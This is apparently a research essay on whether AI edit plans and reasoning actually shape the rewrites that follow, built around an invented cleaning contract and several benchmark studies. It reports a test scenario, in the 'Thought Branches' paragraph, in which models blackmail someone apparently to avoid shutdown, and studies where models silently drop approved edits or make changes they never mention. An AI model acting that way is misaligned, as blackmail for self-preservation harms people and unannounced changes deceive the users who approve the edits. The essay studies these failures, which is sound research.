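Broad properties of the text may be settled much earlier. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) defines planning as the presence of "global attributes", such as length, in the model's internal state before the response begins. A model could have settled on a shorter, more formal notice without having chosen any of its sentences. The item "use more formal words" would then describe something already settled, while the choice between "visitors" and "readers" might be made only as the model writes the list. If so, the output should depend least on the list for obvious or general edits and most for specific, arbitrary ones. None of these studies tested that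 prediction, but it is a good reason to report effects item by item.

Experiments on reasoning suggest that written plans can substantially affect a model's final answer. Bogdan and colleagues took 20 solutions to hard maths problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and had the model continue 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. The researchers chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so either outcome was possible. If a model makes an edit in nearly every rewrite, a plan to make that edit has less room to show an effect.

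In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that a model's written plans affected its actions more than its stated motives did. They studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model went through with the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, but it was visible only when the researchers removed the plan completely. The model tended to restate a deleted plan later, so they had to keep resampling until it no longer did. Similarly, when a model writes "replace 'folks' because it sounds careless", the instruction might shape the rewrite even if the reason doesn't.

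### Text the model would not have written

An altered list may have little effect because it doesn't fit the context. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that, for example, expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other contexts barely changed the model's decisions. Sentences the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. An intervention test with handwritten items could therefore make a model look less dependent on its list than it is.

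A fairer test would let the model write the alternatives. The researcher could have it write many lists for the same notice, then compare the rewrites that follow lists with "visitors" to those that follow lists without it. The model computes its internal state from the text so far, so a hidden intention can pass from the list stage to the rewrite only through the request, the source and the list. If the model was going to write "visitors" regardless of the list, the word would be equally common in rewrites after both kinds of list. The drawback is that lists with "visitors" may also differ in other items.

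*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used natural-sounding replacement reasoning in a test of agents that move files. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked at the start, then swapped the reasoning written for each. When given the reasoning for the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs with Qwen3-8B and 41 of 104 with Qwen3.5-9B.

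A model may also be right to disregard an altered item. If a researcher adds "change 'side door' to 'main door'", a careful model should keep "side door" because the change would misdirect people. Xiong and colleagues allowed for this by counting an open correction as faithful. The two-block prompt gives the model nowhere to write a correction, so a sensible refusal would look as if the list had no influence. Replacing an item with an equally good one, such as "readers" for "visitors", is safer.

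### Checking the tests themselves

Researchers need to check a test of faithfulness on cases where they know the right result. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by editing the facts stored in models. For example, one copy of a model might be edited to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both would answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half of the time.

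No metric beat guessing by a statistically significant margin on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable one rewords the written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored above 50% in all eight combinations of task and model, but the margin was significant in only five. The metric that adds mistakes to the reasoning is the most like an intervention on a plan, and its accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis, was correct on the fact-checking task 82% of the time with Qwen 2.5 7B and 28% with Gemma 2 9B.

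Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these failures. On one task, a check suggested that the edits to the models' knowledge had often not worked. The scoring also treats a tie as a failure, which penalises metrics that give only a pass or a fail. The pass-or-fail version of the "adding mistakes" metric was correct only 7% to 15% of the time with Qwen. This is another reason to compare rates over many rewrites rather than check only whether one rewrite changed.

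The intervention test on an edit list is narrower than these metrics. It shows whether changing the words in the list changes the words in the rewrite, but not how the model chose them. This makes it easier to validate. A researcher could run the test on software that applies listed edits exactly, where the effect should be 100 points if the edit can't happen any other way, and on a model that never sees the list, where the effect should be zero.

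Human readers can't replace this kind of test, because they can't see the process inside the model. In Shen, Wang and colleagues' *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which calls that process "unobservable", two experts labelled over 1,000 pieces of written reasoning from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They saw only the question, the reasoning and the answer, so they looked for eight warning signs in the text, such as skipped steps or a one-sided defence of the chosen option. In one case, a model chose the Irish as an ethnic group whose people love dancing, and the annotation was only that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

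The annotators' final agreement was high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97, but they had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Even perfect agreement would show only that they read the text the same way. The same is true of annotators who compare an edit list with a rewrite.

This also affects how to read the benchmark's ranking of automatic methods. A judge model that assessed the reasoning as a whole matched the human labels fairly well, with F1 scores from 41.6 to 79.2. Adding mistakes to the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed scored from 15.4 to 66.7. But the judge read the same text as the annotators, and its instructions described much the same warning signs they had used. Adding mistakes measured something the annotators couldn't see, so its lower scores don't show that it is worse at detecting causal dependence.

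## What can someone who approves a plan assume about the result?

Someone who approves a list of edits to a contract wants the new version to contain those edits and no others, and doesn't need to know whether the list shaped it. If the model rewrites the text freely, their approval doesn't guarantee that result. The model could drop an approved edit or change something that wasn't on the list, and nobody would have agreed to either.

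### A contract with two errors

Suppose an office manager wants to renew this (invented) cleaning contract:

1. The Cleaner will clean the office every Monday and Thursday.
2. The Client will pay £900 a month, within 30 days of each invoice.
3. Either party may end this contract by giving 30 days' notice.
4. The Cleaner will pay for any damage its staff cause.

The model proposes to change the cleaning days to Tuesday and Friday, raise the fee to £950 and extend the notice period to 60 days. The manager approves all three edits, and the model writes the new contract:

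1. The Cleaner will clean the office every Tuesday and Friday.
2. The Client will pay £950 a month, within 30 days of each invoice.
3. Either party may end this contract by giving 30 days' notice.
4. The Cleaner will pay for any damage its staff cause through negligence.

The notice period is still 30 days, and clause 4 has two extra words that nobody asked for. The manager may sign believing that the office would have two months to find another cleaner and that the cleaning company would pay for a broken monitor however it broke.

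| Check | Notice period still 30 days | "Through negligence" added |
|---|---|---|
| Read the new contract on its own | Easy to miss | Easy to miss |
| Look for each approved edit in the new contract | Found | Missed |
| View the differences between the two versions | Easy to miss | Found |
| Match the differences to the approved edits | Found | Found |

Both faulty clauses would look normal in any cleaning contract, so reading only the new version is a weak check. Software that compares the two versions would highlight "through negligence" but not the notice clause, which didn't change. To catch that error, the manager would have to remember that the notice clause was supposed to change.

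Comparing the differences between the original and revised text with the list of proposed edits finds both errors, because the longer notice period is on the list but was never made, and the "through negligence" change isn't on the list. A judge model could do this comparison, although it would sometimes mark a missing edit as made.

### Losses between one stage and the next

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, measured how often a correction is lost between two stages of a system that lets people edit a model's reasoning directly. A small model condenses the edited reasoning into a hint, and a larger model uses the hint to answer the question again. The condensing happens in the background, so the person who made the correction may never see the hint.

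GPT-4o judged that the hint preserved the person's correction in 538 of 617 cases (87.2%) from a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions with images. The larger model corrected its answer in 479 of those 538 cases (89.0%) and in 55 of the other 79 (69.6%).

Because this comparison is observational, the lost corrections may not have caused the gap. A difficult question may lead to reasoning that is both hard to condense and hard to get right, which would produce a gap on its own. Measuring the harm from lost corrections would require giving the larger model a faithful hint and an unfaithful one for the same question. Even if the lost corrections caused the whole gap, they would explain only about 15 of the 83 failures. In 59 of the 83, the hint preserved the correction and the larger model still didn't fix its answer.

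Even in the 55 successes, the hint may have left out part of the user's correction, because the larger model can solve some problems without it. In one physics problem, two weights of 10 N and 6 N hang from the same string. The user's correction included the net force, 4 N, and an instruction to divide it between the weights according to their mass. The hint left out both and kept only the idea that the weights accelerate together, but the larger model still solved the problem.

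The edits in this study came from users, or from a program that imitated them, so the rates may not apply to edits that a model proposes for itself. Removing the condensing step lowered the correction rate by about 18%, so the step helped despite its losses. Zhou and colleagues also warn that if a user's correction is wrong, the model may follow it faithfully and then justify the result.

Unannounced changes can build up over a long series of approved steps. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models carry out editing tasks in 52 professional fields and then undo them. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The table shows how similar the documents were to the originals after one round trip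 of editing and undoing, and after ten.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |

The damage came mostly from a small number of severe errors that the models didn't mention. These tasks reorganise whole documents, so the scores also include failures at the task itself. Editing the cleaning contract would be much easier. Newer models have since replaced all five. Still, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip and very different scores after ten, so an accurate first revision doesn't show that a model will stay accurate over many.

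Laban and colleagues also gave four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse with them. A model with these tools can in principle change one line and leave the rest of a file alone, but the four models mostly wrote out files instead of using code to make precise changes. A more optimised set of tools might have helped.

### Letting software apply the edits

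Letting software apply exact edits, as PatchWrite does, prevents this kind of damage. In InkSync, the 2023 writing tool from *Beyond the Chat*, the writer sees each suggested replacement in place and accepts or dismisses it. The software discards any suggestion to replace words that aren't in the draft.

With a tool like this, the manager would approve an edit that replaces "giving 30 days' notice" with "giving 60 days' notice". The software would make that change and leave clause 4 alone, so neither error could occur. Such a tool is stricter than most executors that enforce an agent's plan, because the model does nothing more once the manager approves the edit.

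In one study, 52 people revised sales emails for a fictional travel agency, with five minutes for each email. Some used a chat model that gave advice in a side panel, and others used the same chat with edits they could accept in the draft. The second group rated suggestions easier to integrate (4.3 against 3.2 on a five-point scale). This group also left slightly fewer typos and informal phrases in the email (11.6 against 12.8), but that difference could be due to chance.

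A second study tested whether 35 people noticed bad edits. The researchers set up the chat model to make about half of its suggestions false, for example by including a wrong fact about a travel destination. Without help, participants rejected 23.4% of the false edits. They rejected 43.5% when the tool warned them about edits that added new information and offered search queries for checking it. When another participant then audited the emails, the two stages together caught 73%. Participants seem to have always done the task without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

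People can therefore see from an exact edit what they are approving, but they still approve edits without checking them. These participants were under time pressure and had no warning, and they accepted most of the false edits they saw.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used the same kind of edit to improve prose written by models. The model lists weak passages, such as clichés, and writes a replacement for each, then software swaps them in. But for efficiency, the researchers trained models to do all of this in one reply. In the version they evaluated, the model wrote out the finished paragraph itself, so nothing guaranteed that the paragraph matched the listed edits.

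For the evaluation, the trained models produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and a separate scoring model picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked the best version against the first draft and a randomly chosen edited version. The average rank was 1.58 for the best version, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the first draft. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing among the edited versions, especially since the researchers had already removed any that scored below the first draft.

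These rankings don't show whether the listed replacements appeared in the paragraphs. A program could easily check this by applying the replacements to the draft and comparing the result with the paragraph the model wrote. Any mismatch would be a missed edit or an unannounced change.

In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) used exact edits to plant factual errors in summaries, to test whether other models could find them. They compared two methods, in which the model either named a piece of text and its replacement or rewrote the whole summary with an error in it. Two of the researchers judged whether each error was confined to a small part of the text, contradicted the source, was more than trivial and came with a good explanation.

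For Claude 3 Opus, 49% of the exact edits passed all four tests, compared with 30% of the rewrites. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 44% and 21%. The format may not explain the whole difference, since only the prompt for exact edits included examples of good errors.

Surprisingly, Claude 3 Opus confined its changes to a small part of the text slightly less often with exact edits (92%) than with rewrites (97%). The prompt for rewrites allowed at most five changed words, while the prompt for exact edits had no such limit, so a model could replace a whole sentence at once. In the cleaning contract, a model could likewise offer a new version of all of clause 4 as a single edit, and "through negligence" could slip in alongside a change the manager wanted.

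The planted errors also show how hard it can be to find a small change by reading. More than 20 models checked the summaries against their source documents, and all of them missed the error in 60 of the 2,121 altered summaries. In one of these, "during 2009" had become "starting in 2009". The models are old, and current ones may do better. Anyone with both versions could find the change immediately using software that highlights differences.

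### Edits that don't fit the format

String replacement swaps one exact piece of text for another. This guarantees that the software makes the listed change and no other, but the change can still be in the wrong place. The original cleaning contract contains "30 days" twice, first in the payment clause and then in the notice clause. When text appears more than once, InkSync normally offers to change only the first match. An edit from "30 days" to "60 days" would give the manager longer to pay and leave the notice period as it was. Changing every match would alter both clauses. InkSync's designers reduced this risk by instructing the model to include some surrounding words in each edit.

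One edit can also make a later one fail. If it changes words that the later edit quotes, the software won't find the original text. InkSync records such an edit as dismissed, even though nobody dismissed it. A program that applies a whole approved list should at least report which edits failed.

A request like "Make this more formal" is harder to carry out because it doesn't identify any text to replace. A model can turn it into a list of exact edits, as InkSync does with background checkers for typos and for formal and professional language. In the first study, people who had only these checkers still left an average of 7.0 typos and informal phrases in an email, compared with 12.9 for people who edited by hand.

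The author can approve every replacement on such a list and still not know whether the email will sound formal. Tone depends partly on sentence order, rhythm and what the writer leaves out, and someone reading ten small replacements may not notice how they sound together. For an edit like this, judging the finished text makes more sense.

### Passages that go out of date

An exact edit can also make another part of the document wrong. Suppose clause 2 of the original contract had also given the yearly total, £10,800. If software changed £900 to £950 and did nothing else, the manager would get exactly the edits on the list, but the total would be £600 too low.

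*What Else Needs Fixing?*, published in September 2026, distinguishes "direct" edits, which the user names, from "cascade" edits, which follow from them. In one of its examples, a user plans a trip that begins on 14 May, with a flight two days later, a hotel check-in the day after the flight, and a reminder to call the hotel the day before check-in. The user then moves the start of the trip to 17 May, so eight other dates have to move by three days. If software changed only the start date, the flight would leave on 16 May, the day before the trip began.

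Other examples depend on rules instead of simple arithmetic. Marking an invoice as paid changes several fields at once. Raising a system's daily data volume changes the storage estimate, but it changes how the system divides its data only if the new volume crosses a threshold.

The study gave six models 120 requests of this kind. The models returned exact changes for software to apply, so they couldn't damage a document by copying it badly. Given both the document and the conversation that had produced it, they got every change right in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases. Most of their errors were changes they should have listed but didn't. Using software to apply the edits prevents mistakes in carrying out the list, but the list itself can still be wrong or incomplete.

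A reviewer who sees only the two versions of the document may not be able to find what is missing. For example, the trip plan records the date of the flight, but only the conversation shows that the user wanted it two days after the start of the trip. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, got 81.7% of the requests right from the document alone and 90.3% when it also had the conversation.

The study also combined five attempts by the same model. Keeping only the changes that appeared in all five lowered the success rate by 13 to 21 percentage points, because a change was dropped if any attempt missed it. Keeping every change that appeared in at least one attempt led to many unnecessary edits. That may still be the better choice when a person will review the list, because the reviewer can reject unnecessary edits but can't approve a change that isn't listed. The paper recommends showing users every dependent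 change before applying it, but hasn't tested this.

Dependent passages are even harder to find in ordinary prose. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests this with artificial research papers. In one, the user changes a dataset's size from 215 documents to 80. The paper also calls the dataset "medium-scale", and another sentence refers to "a few hundred items". These descriptions no longer fit, even though they don't contain the number 215.

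A program that changed only the sentences targeted by the edit updated 4% of the other sentences that depended on the edit. Find-and-replace throughout the paper updated 75% of them, but none of those with looser wording like "a few hundred items". The five models tested updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of the loosely worded sentences.

The best model, a version of Claude Opus, updated 55.5% of the loosely worded sentences when it wrote a short plan before revising the paper, compared with 70.5% when it didn't. Kruthof doesn't explain the drop. The model may have treated its plan as complete and stopped looking for other sentences to change, or it may have planned the right changes and failed to make them. Someone who approved the plan would want to know which happened, because a better plan would fix only the first problem.

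### What each kind of check costs

The table compares three ways of making sure that a result matches an approved list.

| Approach | Work for the person | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look for each approved edit in the result | One check per edit, which a program or judge model can often do | Unannounced changes; out-of-date passages |
| Let software apply exact edits | Reading the exact wording before approving it | Wrong facts or wrong places in the approved edits; out-of-date passages |
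| Review every difference against the list | More work the more the model changes | Changes that the reader sees but misjudges; out-of-date passages |

After a model has freely rewritten a text, the easiest check is to look for each approved edit. This would have revealed the missing notice period, but it can miss other changes the model made. It makes most sense when an unannounced change would do little harm, as in a party invitation. It's a poor choice for a contract, where two extra words can change who pays for an accident.

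When software applies the edits, most of the person's work moves to before approval. They have to read the proposed wording, and checking facts can take longer than reading. Participants in the second InkSync study spent an average of 44 seconds on each fact they checked, so ten new facts would take about seven minutes. After approval, the person doesn't need to look for omissions or stray changes, provided the software reports any edits it couldn't apply.

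Reviewing all the differences works for any kind of edit, including changes of tone. It would take a minute or two for the cleaning contract, but if the model has rephrased every sentence, the reviewer has to compare the two versions almost word by word. Careful review is slow even for structured documents. The person who checked the drafted answers for *What Else Needs Fixing?* spent more than 32 hours on 150 documents, or about 13 minutes each, and corrected the answers for 22 of them. Most users would be less thorough, and some do no review at all. In a survey of 64 professionals for *Beyond the Chat*, 17% said they copied a model's new version of a document as it was.

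None of the three approaches would reliably find the £10,800 in the contract. It isn't on the approved list, and comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal it because it is the same in both. Someone has to read the unchanged text, or ask a model to search it for anything that depends on the approved edits. The manager could do this before approving the list, add the new total of £11,400 as a fourth edit, and have software apply all four.
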